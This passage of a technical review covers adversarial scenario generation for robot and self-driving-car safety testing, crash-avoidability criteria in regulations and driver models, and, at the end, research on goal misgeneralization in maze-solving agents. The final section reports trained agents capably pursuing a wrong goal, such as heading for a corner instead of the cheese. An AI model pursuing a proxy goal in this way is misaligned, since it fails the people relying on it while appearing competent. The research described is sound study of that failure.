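So and colleagues compared FGE with eight other methods, including domain randomization, PAIRED, ACCEL, SFL and FARR. The main tasks were a simple falling game, a car on a circular track with two other cars, a hopper on two floating platforms, a cheetah on a moving platform, and an aircraft following another in formation. They called a scenario hard if domain randomization never learned to stay safe in it during any training run, but at least one other method did. In the tasks simulated with the MuJoCo physics engine, FGE covered over 50% more of the hard scenarios than the best earlier method.

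FGE's gain came from practicing rare, difficult scenarios more often. When the hopper starts near the gap between the platforms, it needs a special recovery move to avoid falling through. FGE quickly learned to stay safe on the flat parts, and the classifier marked those starting positions as feasible. Practice then shifted to the remaining positions until about a third of it took place at the gap, and the robot eventually learned the move. PAIRED, FARR, ACCEL and SFL did not concentrate on the gap, which So and colleagues attribute largely to errors in estimating regret. In the rare scenarios on the circular track, the car could stay safe only by overtaking through a tight space. FGE practiced these far more than a competing method that crashed in them.

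Further tests on the driving task support this explanation. Without practice on scenarios marked infeasible, FGE covered far fewer hard scenarios. Removing the rehearsal list made it lose more of the scenarios that domain randomization could already handle.

A version of Pinto and colleagues' failure-maximizing adversary had the second-best coverage of hard scenarios in three of the five main tasks, so searching for failures can evidently uncover difficult but solvable cases even when nothing stops the search from choosing impossible ones. This version also lost more of the easy scenarios than any other method, because the training was too unstable for the robot to keep what it had already learned.

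FGE's coverage was close to 100% in every main task, but So and colleagues could not calculate the true safe set for these robots, so they counted a scenario as feasible if any of the compared methods had stayed safe in it. The total therefore leaves out any solvable scenario in which every method failed. In four of the five tasks, when only one method passed a scenario, that method was nearly always FGE, so FGE's own successes helped to define the set it was measured against. The ranking of the methods is still informative, but FGE's share of all the truly solvable scenarios could be well below 100%.

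Finding the boundary of that set may become harder as a robot improves. In *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*, Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026) study methods that use failures to learn which states are feasible. A safer policy produces fewer failures to learn from, and they prove that the bound on the estimation error rises as the share of failures falls. This may affect FGE less because it keeps returning to scenarios it has not passed.

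Randomness is a more serious problem for FGE, because a single success may be luck. Suppose a robot stands in random gusts so strong that even the best policy keeps it upright only 10% of the time. That policy would still have an 88% chance of at least one safe run in 20 attempts, after which FGE would permanently record the scenario as solvable. FARR can handle randomness because λ applies to an average return, but estimating an average takes many runs. In the robot experiments, Lanier and colleagues used 100 runs for each pairing of a policy with a pattern of forces.

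## Simulated crashes for self-driving cars

Dangerous encounters are rare on real roads, so developers of self-driving cars create them in simulators. A scenario generator steers one or more other vehicles into the path of the tested car and records whether the car crashes. If the generator earns a point for every crash, it can score well by having several vehicles close in on the car from different sides until no driver could escape. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, describes an algorithm that counted every collision as critical, including some that were a pedestrian's fault.

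Researchers therefore try to determine which crashes the car could have avoided. They search for an escape path after the crash, leave the car an escape path during the attack, or use a formula for braking distance.

### Searching for an escape path

Rempe, Philion and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*, presented a generator called STRIVE, which alters eight-second recordings of real traffic. It keeps the first two seconds and changes the other six. A neural network trained on real traffic represents each vehicle's future path as a short list of numbers and estimates how likely that path is. STRIVE repeats four steps 200 times:

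1. Convert the numbers into paths for all the other vehicles.
2. Run the tested planner, the software that chooses the car's path, among those vehicles.
3. Measure how close the likeliest attacker comes to the car. Add penalties for unlikely paths, for departing from the recording, for leaving the road and for collisions among the other vehicles.
4. Adjust the numbers to reduce the total.

After a crash, STRIVE keeps the other vehicles close to their crash paths and searches for a path on which the tested car hits nothing. This path has to stay safe for eight seconds rather than six, so that avoiding one crash doesn't leave the car in a position where another is inevitable. If the search fails, STRIVE discards the scenario.

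Rempe and colleagues attacked two planners. One repeated the recorded path and never reacted. It crashed in 43.7% of the altered scenes, and the search found an escape from 82.4% of those crashes. The other planner followed lanes and could brake or accelerate, but could not change lanes. It crashed in 1.2% of the original scenes and 27.4% of the altered ones, and the search found an escape from 86.8% of the crashes.

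A looser version of STRIVE, which had fewer penalties and let all the vehicles attack at once, shows how misleading the crash count can be. The lane-following planner's crash rate rose to 45.9% of scenes, but the share of crashes with a known escape fell to 58.1%. Per 100 scenes, avoidable crashes rose only from about 24 to 27, while crashes without a known escape, which may have been unavoidable, rose from about 4 to 19.

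But the search can miss an escape. Rempe and colleagues checked this by running the lane-following planner with 432 combinations of settings, such as its top speed and strongest acceleration. On average, 29.8% of the combinations avoided the crash in scenarios where the search had found an escape, compared with 11.8% in scenarios where it had not. The search therefore tends to discard harder scenarios, but some of those are solvable.

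Using the planner's own settings as the reference would have caused a different error. Every combination of settings crashed in most of the head-on scenarios because the planner could not change lanes. These scenarios were impossible for that planner but not necessarily for a car, and they led Rempe and colleagues to identify this limitation as a flaw. But they excluded all scenarios in which every combination crashed when they later measured how much tuning had improved the planner. Tuning reduced the crash rate in the remaining scenarios from 68.6% to 51.4%, but these figures leave out many of the crashes that a lane change might have prevented.

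### Leaving an escape open during the attack

*FREA* (Chen, Lei and colleagues, 2024) aims to prevent unavoidable crashes while the attack is under way. It uses the car's safe set, which the paper calls the *largest feasible region*. A neural network learns this region from recorded drives by several driving programs, including drives that ended badly. The adversary controls nearby vehicles and learns by trial and error. It earns rewards for aggressive moves while the car stays inside the region, but once the car leaves or is about to leave, it earns rewards only for moves that help the car return.

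At intersections in one simulated town, the tested car crashed in 5% of cases with FREA, compared with 37.5% for a similar adversary trained without the region and 76.7% for an earlier generator called KING. FREA still produced more near misses than ordinary traffic. An adversary with a fixed penalty for pushing the car out of the region caused crashes in 11.25% of cases, so the crash rate also depends on how the region is used in training.

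Despite the low crash rate, the car was often outside the learned region. Chen and colleagues report an "infeasible ratio", based on that region, of 31.1% for FREA and 35.6% for the adversary trained without the region. In a second town, the figures were 27.2% and 51.2%. Many of the situations outside the region evidently did not end in a crash, possibly because the network learned to avoid coming within a set distance of another vehicle, which is stricter than avoiding contact. Error in the learned region may be another reason, since Chen and colleagues found that the region changed with the training settings, mainly because they had limited data.

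*SaFeR* (Cui, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combines a similar region with a model of ordinary driving. Twice a second, it chooses the attacking vehicle's acceleration and turning rate from 3,969 combinations. It first keeps the 20 that the model rates most likely for a human driver. Among those that leave the tested car inside the region, it picks the one that brings the vehicles closest together. If none keeps the car inside, it picks the one that comes closest to doing so.

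Cui and colleagues tested SaFeR and four earlier generators on 1,000 scenes from Waymo's driving data. They first measured the collision rate while the tested car repeated its recorded path without reacting. They then measured the solution rate while a planner that could react, DiffusionPlanner, drove the car. The last column of the table is the product of the two rates. This assumes that the solution rate applies to the scenes that ended in a crash, as it does for STRIVE.

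| Generator | Collision rate | Solution rate | Solvable crashes per 100 scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReGentS | 73.3% | 51.0% | 37 |
| FREA | 53.6% | 71.9% | 39 |
| SAFE-SIM | 61.6% | 54.9% | 34 |
| ADV-BMT | 91.5% | 32.4% | 30 |
| SaFeR | 76.1% | 86.5% | 66 |

ADV-BMT caused the most crashes, but on that assumption it produced the fewest solvable ones. The pattern was the same on 1,000 scenes from another dataset, where its collision rate was 87.7% and its solvable rate was 31.0%. FREA's collision rate is far higher here than in its own study, where the tested car could react, so collision rates from different studies are not comparable.

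The region accounts for much of SaFeR's advantage. Without it, the collision rate rose to 82.7% and the solution rate fell to 52.7%. Limiting the attacker to likely movements matters more for realism than for solvability. When Cui and colleagues let the attacker choose from 100 combinations instead of 20, the solution rate fell only to 80.1%, but the attacker's speeds and accelerations became much less like those of real traffic.

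Cui and colleagues' test shows that one planner, DiffusionPlanner, did not avoid most of ADV-BMT's crashes. This does not establish their conclusion that those crashes were theoretically unavoidable. DiffusionPlanner also drove the car in a third of the data used to learn SaFeR's region, so the region may favor situations that this planner handles well. When the planner does avoid a crash, that is good evidence that the scenario was solvable, because it had to react without knowing what the attacker would do next. But the test would be a poor way to find flaws in DiffusionPlanner itself, since every crash it failed to avoid would count as unsolvable.

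### A formula for braking distance

*Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) replaces the search and the learned region with a simple physical rule. A language model directs two cars around the tested car on a simulated highway, choosing a speed and a position from eight options for each of the two in every ten-second period. A stronger language model suggests a new approach when crashes stop becoming more frequent or happening sooner.

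The rule covers the last two seconds before a crash. The crash counts as avoidable if, at any sampled moment, the tested car had at least 5 metres of room to one side, or if the clear distance ahead was greater than

v²/(2a) + 1.5 m

where v is the car's speed and a is its braking, which Ghazal and colleagues set at 6.5 m/s². At 20 m/s (72 km/h), the distance is 400/13 + 1.5, or about 32 metres. A crash from that speed counts as avoidable if the car had 40 metres clear ahead. If it never had more than 25 metres, with traffic close on both sides, the crash counts as unavoidable.

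The researchers compared Teach-to-Crash with PAFOT, which evolves scenarios on the same grid of positions, and ChatScene, which uses a language model to turn descriptions into simulator code. The tested car had a target speed of 60 or 48 miles per hour, and each method ran ten times at each speed.

| Generator | Crashes, 60 mph | Avoidable share, 60 mph | Crashes, 48 mph | Avoidable share, 48 mph |
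|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatScene | 52.4% | 23.6% | 75.7% | 78.7% |
| PAFOT | 77.7% | 30.9% | 80.5% | 30.8% |
| Teach-to-Crash | 91.1% | 39.8% | 90.5% | 80.3% |

Here the generator with the most crashes also had the largest avoidable share, so a high crash count and a high avoidable share don't always conflict. But Teach-to-Crash had an advantage in avoidable share because its prompt asked for avoidable crashes, and both language models were given information on which recent crashes the rule had classed as avoidable. Its result at 60 mph also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points.

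The two-second limit can make a crash count as unavoidable even when the car made an obvious mistake. Suppose the car drives into a stationary lorry at 60 mph on a straight, otherwise empty road and never brakes. Two seconds before impact, it is 54 metres away, but the formula requires 57. Unless there is enough room to one side, the crash counts as unavoidable, although the lorry was in view for much longer than two seconds. At 48 mph, the car is 43 metres away and the formula requires 37, so the same kind of crash counts as avoidable. This may explain some of the difference between the two speeds in the table, though PAFOT's share hardly changed.

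The formula also treats a moving car ahead as if it were standing still. A car travelling at 20 m/s, 4 metres behind another moving at a steady 18 m/s, will hit it in two seconds unless it brakes. By braking at 6.5 m/s², the rear car could match the other's speed while closing the gap by only about 30 centimetres, but the formula requires 32 metres. The rule can also be too generous, because it counts 5 metres of side room even if that room opens up a tenth of a second before impact, when no car could use it.

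Ghazal and colleagues say that they chose these thresholds themselves and that the avoidable share is weak evidence that a scenario reveals a correctable flaw. The rule takes few resources to apply, which helps when comparing large batches of crashes, but it is much less reliable for deciding whether a particular crash was the car's fault.

Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ScenePilot*, use a fuller formula that accounts for both vehicles' speeds and how far they could move sideways before impact, though it still assumes that drivers react instantly. Their adversary tries to cause crashes that, according to the formula, braking or steering could prevent. They argue that FREA's region depends too much on the driving program under test. By definition, the region covers every possible policy, but a network that learns it from recorded drives may miss manoeuvres that none of the recorded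 programs used.

ScenePilot caused crashes in 89.3% of runs, compared with 83.1% for ChatScene, averaged over eight kinds of traffic scenario and three simple controllers. The controllers received only four inputs: the distance to the next point on the route, the car's speed, its turning rate, and whether a vehicle was in front. They could not detect a car approaching from the side, so they had no information with which to avoid such a crash, even if avoiding it was physically possible.

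Tests with other driving systems give better evidence that the scenarios were solvable. Ruan and colleagues generated 100 left-turn scenarios and replayed them on seven systems. The three simple controllers crashed in 57% to 88% of them, but the simulator's autopilot crashed in only 11%, and TransFuser, which drives from raw sensor data, crashed in 16%. At least 89 of the 100 scenarios could therefore be driven without a crash.

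Further training also showed that many crashes were avoidable. One of the simple controllers crashed in 85.4% of test scenarios at first and in 7.2% after training on ScenePilot's scenarios, with the same four inputs. But the researchers trained it separately for each kind of scenario, so it may have learned to predict the attack. For example, it could have learned to slow down before every right turn because an attacker had often appeared there, which an ordinary driver would not know.

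### What the driver could have known

STRIVE's escape search has a larger advantage of this kind because it uses the attacker's entire future path. In one example, the car avoids a crash in a roundabout by never entering it, although nothing looks dangerous at that point. Like the T-maze with a hidden goal, this scenario can be solved only in hindsight. Rempe and colleagues acknowledge that such solutions are unrealistic.

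*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a reaction time. The search can change the tested car's original path only after the attack is observable and a further delay has passed. When the attacker is a car braking ahead, the attack becomes observable at the start of any braking that stays above 2 m/s² for at least 0.4 seconds, and the delay is 0.6 seconds. At 20 m/s, the tested car covers another 12 metres during the delay, which would raise the stopping distance in the earlier example from 32 to 44 metres. The roundabout escape would not count, because the car would have changed its path before there was anything to react to.

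Even with the delay, the search uses the attacker's future movements, so it could send the car left because the attacker is about to swerve right. Zeng and colleagues therefore also test whether a fixed braking response avoids the crash. If it does, avoiding the crash required no knowledge of the future. Where braking fails, a driver might still have escaped by steering in response to what was visible.

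None of these tests shows that the car's sensors could detect the threat. *Automated and Complete Generation of Traffic Scenarios at Road Junctions* (2024) instead counts a collision as avoidable if the camera and the laser scanner both detected the other road user in at least 90% of the last 60 frames, or 2.7 of the last three seconds. At the test speed of 3 m/s, that leaves plenty of time to stop. The analysis excludes all other collisions. This makes sense if a building blocked the view, but it would also exclude cases where the detection software missed a pedestrian in plain sight, which is one of the most serious flaws a car can have. A simulator can distinguish the two cases by checking whether anything stood between the car and the pedestrian.

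Earlier mistakes by the tested car are harder to deal with. Suppose the car follows another at 20 m/s with a gap of 5 metres, and the car ahead brakes as hard as it can. If both cars brake equally well and the rear one reacts after 0.6 seconds, it needs a gap of 20 × 0.6 = 12 metres to avoid a crash. With only 5 metres, it cannot stop in time, and with traffic on both sides it cannot swerve. A test that begins when the front car brakes classes the crash as unavoidable, although the tested car could have prevented it by keeping a longer gap.

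This may have affected the results for Teach-to-Crash, because Ghazal and colleagues set the following distance to 5 metres at both speeds, while the same calculation requires 16 metres at 60 mph. Some crashes that their rule classed as unavoidable may therefore have resulted from the tested car's own settings.

Starting the test earlier would catch such mistakes, but it would also bring back the hindsight problem, since a search that begins early enough can avoid almost any crash by choosing another road. The tester must decide which precautions a driver should take before any threat is visible, such as keeping a safe gap or slowing down near a blind corner. Legal models of a careful driver are one attempt to define these precautions, which cannot be derived from physics.

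## Driving rules that set aside unpreventable crashes

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car on motorways at up to 130 km/h. Such a system must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". An annex sets out a simulation of a "competent and careful human driver" in the same situation, and if the simulated driver crashes, the scenario counts as unpreventable. Regulators who approve self-driving cars therefore have to decide how early a careful driver would notice a threat and how hard that driver would brake.

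The simulated driver serves as the reference policy and, unlike the escape searches in scenario generators, responds only to what has already happened.

The regulation also covers mistakes that a car makes before any threat appears. At 60 km/h, the system must stay at least 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 metres, behind the car in front. It must avoid a collision even if the car in front brakes as hard as it can, unless that car had just cut in and shortened the gap. A system that follows at 5 metres and crashes has therefore failed, even though it could not have stopped in time once the car in front braked.

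### One cut-in, three tests

The annex offers two driver models as guidance, and in both the driver can brake but not steer. In Model 1, the driver notices a cut-in when the centre of the other car is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and brakes only if a collision is less than 2 seconds away at the current speeds. Braking starts after another 0.75 seconds and takes a further 0.6 seconds to reach 7.6 m/s².

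Model 2 predicts whether the two cars' paths will cross and compares the gap with a safe distance. It starts braking 0.75 seconds after it detects a risk, decelerating at up to 4 m/s² for a distant threat and up to 6 m/s² for an urgent one.

The main text of the regulation has a separate rule for cut-ins. It applies when the other car is slower, keeps a steady speed and has been visibly moving sideways for at least 0.72 seconds before its front tyre is 0.3 metres over the lane marking. The system must avoid a collision if, at that moment,

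time to collision > v/(2 × 6) + 0.35

where v is the closing speed in metres per second. The first term is the gap that closes while the system brakes to the other car's speed at 6 m/s², which is v²/(2 × 6), divided by v to express it as a time to collision. The second allows 0.35 seconds for reacting.

Suppose the system is driving at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and a car in the next lane, travelling at 20 m/s, moves over at 1 m/s sideways. The lanes are 3.5 metres wide and both cars are 1.8 metres wide. The gap between the cars is 20 metres when the other car is 0.375 metres off the centre of its lane.

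- **Model 1** closes 11.5 metres of the gap before it brakes, which leaves 8.5. It needs about 9.5 metres to slow to the other car's speed, so it crashes.
- **Model 2** detects the risk as soon as the sideways movement starts, and still has about 16 metres when it begins to brake. Even gentle braking at 4 m/s² needs only about 14 metres, so it avoids the crash.
- **The cut-in rule** requires a time to collision of more than 10/12 + 0.35, or 1.18 seconds. The tyre reaches the critical line when the gap is 12.25 metres, or 1.23 seconds, so the system must avoid the collision.

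The table repeats the calculation for a longer and a shorter gap.

| Gap at the start | Model 1 | Model 2 | Cut-in rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m | Preventable | Preventable | Must avoid |
| 20 m | Unpreventable | Preventable | Must avoid |
| 13 m | Unpreventable | Unpreventable | No duty |

The two models can therefore disagree about the same cut-in, so whether a crash counts against the system may depend on which one the tester uses. If the assumed sideways speed were 2 m/s instead of 1 m/s, the movement would be visible for only 0.58 seconds before the tyre reached the line, and the cut-in rule would not apply, whatever the gap. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) criticizes the regulation for adopting such simplified descriptions without further consideration, and compares how the driver models perform in recorded traffic and in simplified versions of the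 same scenarios.

### Testing the models against real drivers

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested both models on 38 near-crashes from a large American study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving. In each, a slower car cut in and the driver braked in time. The researchers removed the driver's braking from the reconstruction and let each model respond instead.

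Model 1 crashed in three of the 38 events. Without braking, 24 would have ended in a crash, so the model failed to prevent one in eight of those. It usually braked later than the real driver, by a median of half a second. All three crashes involved a car that moved sideways quickly. Model 1 responds no faster to a sudden cut-in, because its reaction time is fixed and starts only when the other car leaves the middle of its lane.

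These three events are strong evidence against Model 1, because the drivers avoided crashing, which shows that the scenarios were solvable. The regulation's method would have classed them as unpreventable and excused a system that crashed in them. The drivers were not a specially skilled group. Two-thirds were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues think they were probably no safer than average.

Model 2 avoided every crash, but it braked earlier than the real driver in 28 of the 38 events, and more than two seconds earlier in five. It once braked for a car two lanes away. Such a cautious model could class a crash as preventable even though no careful driver would have avoided it. For example, a car might drift slightly towards the lane marking, stay there for a second or two and then swerve across. Model 2 would already have slowed down because of the drift, which most drivers would ignore.

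The near-crashes cannot show how often this happens, because the human drivers avoided crashing in all of them. Olleja and colleagues recommend also testing the models on real crashes, where the limits of human drivers are visible.

### Asking who caused the crash

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), a safety model based on fault, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They point out that no car can prevent every crash, since a car boxed in by traffic cannot escape a neighboring car that steers into it. They therefore require a self-driving car never to cause a crash, and define "cause" by formal rules about distance and right of way. If every road user followed these rules, there would be no collisions.

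The rule for following another car sets a minimum distance of

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate at up to a during that time and then brakes at b or harder, while the front car brakes at no more than B. The formula covers the worst case within these limits.

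Someone has to choose the limits. For two cars travelling at 20 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 seconds, a of 2 m/s² and B of 8 m/s², the safe distance is about 40 metres if b is 4 m/s², but only 22 metres if b is 6 m/s². A car that follows at 30 metres and hits the one in front is at fault under the first setting but may not be under the second. Physics does not determine which setting is right, because b depends on how hard a following driver ought to be prepared to brake.

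A driver can also be at fault for a crash that the other car could have prevented. In the cut-in with a 25-metre gap, the safe distance at those speeds is about 70 metres, even with the higher value of b. The driver who cut in is therefore at fault under RSS, although both UN models class the crash as preventable. A system that made no attempt to brake would pass a test based only on blame. RSS addresses this with a further rule that a car must avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another. Regulation 157 contains almost the same requirement.

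### Waymo's attentive driver

The robotaxi company Waymo compares its cars with a simulated driver called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". This driver is never drunk, tired or distracted and always watches the right part of the road, so it is better than any real person over a long period. Its response time varies. *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conditions* (Engström, Liu and colleagues, 2022) models drivers as expecting traffic to behave normally and reacting once there is enough evidence that it will not. A sudden swerve provides that evidence faster than a slow drift, a distinction Model 1 does not make.

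Waymo's researchers then tested both drivers in reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, as the vehicle that had to respond to someone else's mistake (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2022, *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System Using a Human Driver Behavior Reference Model in Reconstructed Fatal Collisions*). NIEON prevented 62.5% of the crashes and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%, while Waymo's system prevented 75% and reduced the risk by 93%.

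Waymo's system therefore avoided at least one crash in eight that the attentive driver did not. A test that set aside every crash NIEON could not prevent would have left these out, although a car with Waymo's sensors and brakes could avoid them. The remaining quarter may or may not have been impossible to avoid. Waymo built the system, the reference driver and the simulation, so the comparison is weaker evidence than an outside test would be.

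### The careful and competent driver in law

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a similar standard without a formula. It requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles, which must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and that their use makes the roads safer overall. A careful and competent driver is safer than the average one, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

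The details were still unsettled in late 2026. The government had consulted on a draft statement. According to ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), the draft covers topics including anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather and behaving predictably. ITS UK, a transport technology industry association, supported the draft. *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules* (Salisbury, 2026) reports that MPs had since debated the safety of automated vehicles and that a trade body wanted compulsory standards for the technicians who work on them.

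Many of these principles concern routine driving, so a simulated driver that only brakes in emergencies cannot test them. In *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*, Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024) object that simulated tests focus on avoiding collisions and do not match what regulators require. They propose also judging a car's general driving.

The same standard now applies internationally beyond lane keeping. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a system must match or exceed a competent human driver. The rules set no fixed performance figures, according to *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary by the law firm Bennett Jones. Manufacturers must instead make a documented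 case, supported by simulation, track tests and driving on real roads.

That gives manufacturers some choice over the reference policy. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) summarizes a British proposal that would have them explain how they determine and apply the human standard. They could use a simulated reference driver or assess the system's behavior directly. As the cut-in example shows, two reasonable choices of reference driver can lead to different conclusions about the same crash, so a regulator would need to examine the choice of driver as closely as the test results.

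Carmakers object that the standard is too vague. In comments on a draft of the global rules, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most manufacturers selling cars in the United States, argued that no one can yet measure the level of a competent and careful driver. It also called a separate requirement, that a system's driving "shall not cause collisions", unachievable because of stopping distances and other road users' unpredictable behavior. But under a definition of "cause" like the one in RSS, a crash that another driver forces on the car would not break the rule. The Alliance wanted a ban on unreasonable risk instead, but Regulation 157 defines that as more risk than a competently and carefully driven car poses, which raises the same measurement problem.

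### Holding machines to a higher standard

The human driver models include delays that a machine need not have. In the cut-in with a gap of 13 metres, both models crash and the cut-in rule imposes no duty. But a system that waits for the same cue as Model 1 and brakes equally hard would avoid the crash if it reacted in 0.2 seconds instead of 1.15, because it would have 11 metres left when it started to brake and need only 9.5. Its regret would be zero. A system that copied the human delay would crash, even though the scenario was solvable with the information given.

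The annex to Regulation 157 predicts that systems will be able to prevent crashes in some scenarios that are "unpreventable" for people. The regulation also requires systems to avoid any collision that can safely be avoided, even if a human could not avoid it. But it gives no method for identifying the scenarios in which only a machine could prevent a crash. In practice, a system that crashes in one is likely to be excused unless someone shows that a machine could have avoided the crash.

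Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted a much higher standard for overall safety. They put the human rate at about one death per million hours of driving and assumed that society would accept machines only if the rate were a thousand times lower. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *The Enemy of Good*, a RAND Corporation study, give the main argument against waiting for such a large improvement. In most of the futures they modelled, allowing cars on the road when they were only slightly safer than the average driver saved more lives than waiting until they were nearly perfect.

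That argument is about when to allow cars on the road, and a regulator could accept it and still count avoidable crashes as flaws. Approval tests could use a careful human as the reference, while tests meant to find faults could use the best system that has driven the same scenario with comparable sensors and brakes. The 13-metre crash would then not block approval, but engineers would still have to investigate it.

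## Mazes that expose a wrongly learned goal

A trained agent can fail even when it has the skills it needs, because it has learned to pursue the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) tests whether regret-based adversaries can find and correct such failures. Its main example is a simulated mouse that gets a reward for reaching cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner, so a mouse that heads for the corner gets almost as much reward as one that heads for the cheese. If someone later puts the cheese elsewhere, the mouse that heads for the corner still gets there easily but may never reach the cheese.

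This kind of failure is called *goal misgeneralization*. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) defines it as occurring when an agent earns low reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward from the intended one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of an agent that learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that the 2022 definition does not specify how low the reward has to be.

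### Two theorems about rare mazes

To set a threshold, Abdel Sadek and colleagues sort mazes into two kinds. In an *ordinary* maze (the paper's "non-distinguishing level"), such as one with the cheese in the corner, every policy that is ideal for the wrong goal is also ideal for the right one. In a *revealing* maze (a "distinguishing level"), at least one policy that is ideal for the wrong goal falls short of the best return by more than a constant C. Revealing mazes make up a share α of the training mazes and a larger share β of the mazes the agent meets in use. Returns run from 0 to 1, and U(π, Λ) is the average return of policy π over a mix of mazes Λ.

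Theorem 1 is about standard training, which maximizes the average return but in practice stops slightly short of the maximum, say within ε. If α ≤ ε, some policy π is ideal for the wrong goal in use and also satisfies

U(π, Λ_train) ≥ max over π′ of U(π′, Λ_train) − ε

U(π, Λ_use) < max over π′ of U(π′, Λ_use) − βC

The policy loses nothing in ordinary mazes and at most 1 in revealing ones, so its average loss in training is at most α. In use, it loses more than C in a share β of the mazes. For example, if 1% of the training mazes are revealing, a mouse that always goes to the corner is within 0.01 of the best average, and training may stop there. If 90% of the mazes in use are revealing and C is 0.8, the same mouse loses more than 0.72 on average.

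Theorem 2 is about a policy whose largest regret is within ε of the smallest possible. For every mix of mazes Λ, such a policy satisfies

U(π, Λ) ≥ max over π′ of U(π′, Λ) − ε

The mouse sees the whole maze, so a single policy can do the best possible in every maze, and the smallest possible maximum regret is zero. The policy's regret is then at most ε in each maze and therefore at most ε on average, however rare the revealing mazes were in training. If the adversary finds only mazes within η of the largest regret, the bound weakens to ε + η. (A mouse with a limited view would also face the irreducible regret discussed earlier.)

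Theorem 2 requires training to stay within 0.01 of the best return in every maze. This is much harder than staying within 0.01 on average, as Theorem 1 requires, and Theorem 2 doesn't show that any training method can achieve it. Theorem 1 shows only that the wrong goal can survive standard training, and experiments are needed to measure how often it does.

### Why maximizing failure does not help

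A failure-maximizing adversary can't be relied on to correct a mouse that ignores the cheese, even though such a mouse fails in revealing mazes. The adversary can do just as well with a maze where the cheese is unreachable. The table compares three policies, ignoring the small bonus for speed.

| Policy | Cheese in the corner | Cheese elsewhere | Cheese walled in | Worst return | Largest regret |
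|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the cheese | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Go to the corner | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Stay still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All three policies have a worst return of 0, so the worst-case rule ranks them equally. Minimax regret ranks the first highest because only that policy has zero regret everywhere.

A solvable maze can have the same effect if even its best route earns little. Suppose rewards shrink quickly with time, and the third maze is so long that its best route earns only 0.2. That route happens to pass through the corner. One mouse always goes straight to the cheese and earns 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 in the three mazes. Another always visits the corner first and earns 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2. Both have a worst return of 0.2, so the worst-case rule again ranks them equally, although the second mouse earns 0.6 less in the middle maze. In general, the rule ignores any loss that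 leaves the return at or above the best achievable in the harshest maze.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this by making the adversary store the mazes with the lowest returns. In the corner task, the mouse could not reach the cheese in about 80% of the stored mazes, compared with about 18% of randomly generated mazes with the cheese in the corner. When every generated maze was one that could expose the wrong goal, the unsolvable share was about 50%, up from 7%. The trained mice hardly learned to pursue any goal and did badly even in ordinary mazes. The researchers suspect that the adversary found mazes where the mouse never earned a reward, so the mouse had nothing to learn from.

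### Three tasks and two estimates of regret

The main experiments used three tasks on a 13-by-13 grid in which each cell had a 25% chance of being a wall.

| Task | Rewarded goal | Wrong goal | Ordinary maze | Revealing maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Go to the corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese elsewhere |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Go to the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish apart |
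| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

Opening a chest uses up a key. Collecting every key works well when keys are scarce but wastes time when chests are scarce. The classification is only approximate in this task, since some layouts with ten keys don't penalize a mouse for collecting them all.

The researchers varied the share of revealing mazes from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. They compared domain randomization with two regret-based methods, robust PLR and ACCEL. Robust PLR replays stored high-regret mazes, and ACCEL also edits them. In the main experiments, the edits could not turn an ordinary maze into a revealing one. In the corner task, for instance, edits could change walls or move the mouse's starting point but could not move the cheese.

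Both regret-based methods were tested with two estimates of regret. The *exact* estimate subtracts the mouse's latest average return from the best possible return, which a program calculates. In the cheese tasks, the best return is γᵈ⁻¹, where d is the number of steps in the shortest route to the cheese and γ is 0.999. A 50-step route is therefore worth about 0.95, and an unreachable cheese is worth 0. In keys and chests, the program checks all 21,600 orders in which the mouse could collect three keys and open three chests. The *sampled* estimate replaces the calculated best return with the highest return the mouse has ever achieved in that maze. Unlike MaxMC, it doesn't depend on the agent's predictions, but it works only if the mouse has succeeded at least once.

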